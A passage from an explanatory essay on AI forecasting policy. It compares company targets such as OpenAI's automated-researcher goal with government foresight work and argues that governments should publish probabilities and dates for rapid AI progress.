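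The companies also know things that official forecasters do not, such as how their unreleased models perform. British testers see some of these models early, but only what the companies choose to show them. An AI company is therefore unlikely to learn much about its own future from a government forecast. The forecast could matter more to hospitals, schools, power companies and regulators, which have to adapt to AI and have no laboratories of their own. The chip roadmaps, by contrast, were read mainly by those building the technology.

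The speed of progress is another difference. The answers in Japan's newest survey were more than a year and a half old when it was published. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, it grows more than sixtyfold in that time. A survey run every five years cannot keep up with this, although it may still be useful for subjects such as earthquakes or batteries.

AI companies fill the gap with their own dates. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a goal is partly a forecast and partly a plan, because the company is predicting what it will build and fund itself. The company also decides whether it has met the goal. Nobody outside OpenAI had agreed on what an automated intern must be able to do, whereas outsiders could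 check the width of a line on a chip with a microscope.

Todd's rule for company leaders is based on shorter forecasts, but as a rough guide it implies that a goal set for 18 months ahead would take 18 to 54 months, which would put the automated researcher's arrival between March 2028 and March 2031. As with the published dates for chips, OpenAI's date may also lead rivals to hurry if they believe it, along with suppliers of chips and electricity. But an AI company's announcement gives rivals only a deadline, whereas the chip companies also shared a list of unsolved problems.

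### Should governments publish dates?

Lifland and Kokotajlo argue for exact predictions from their own experience. They put many checkable claims into "AI 2027", and a year later they could measure their errors and revise their forecasts. Nobody can test the five British scenarios this way, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of all of them. Bengio also favours more precision. He added forecasts and scenarios to the 2026 Safety Report to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes, though he and his colleagues recommend planning for several at once.

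The Government Office for Science takes the opposite view on probabilities, and the AI Security Institute measures only what has already happened. Their caution has some support, because experts' odds for 2030 were out of date within months. An official date would also have more influence than a private one. Departments might plan around it as if it were certain, and other governments might read it as a declaration of intent, as Americans did with China's plan. Cuhls's objection to scoring forecasts also applies, because a forecast will look wrong if ministers heed its warning and prevent the outcome.

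That last problem is the easiest to solve. Forecasters can state what will happen if policy does not change, as the British scenarios already do, and score those forecasts only if policy stayed the same.

The argument from deep uncertainty is less convincing. A ministry with a limited budget cannot decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off without some idea of how likely it is. Suppose a program would prevent £10 billion of damage if AI progress accelerated sharply and would otherwise be useless. The program is worth up to £2 billion if the chance of such an acceleration is 20%, as AI forecasting experts estimated, but only up to £800 million if it is 8%, as superforecasters estimated. If the central office gives no figure, each department will assume its own, probably without writing it down. That defeats the office's stated purpose of giving the whole government a shared baseline.

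Even if the institute leaves out the date, anyone who knows the length of task that AI can manage today and how fast that length is doubling can work out when it will reach a week or a month. If the institute does not make this calculation, journalists and software vendors will, and they are less likely to mention that the estimate rests on six long tasks.
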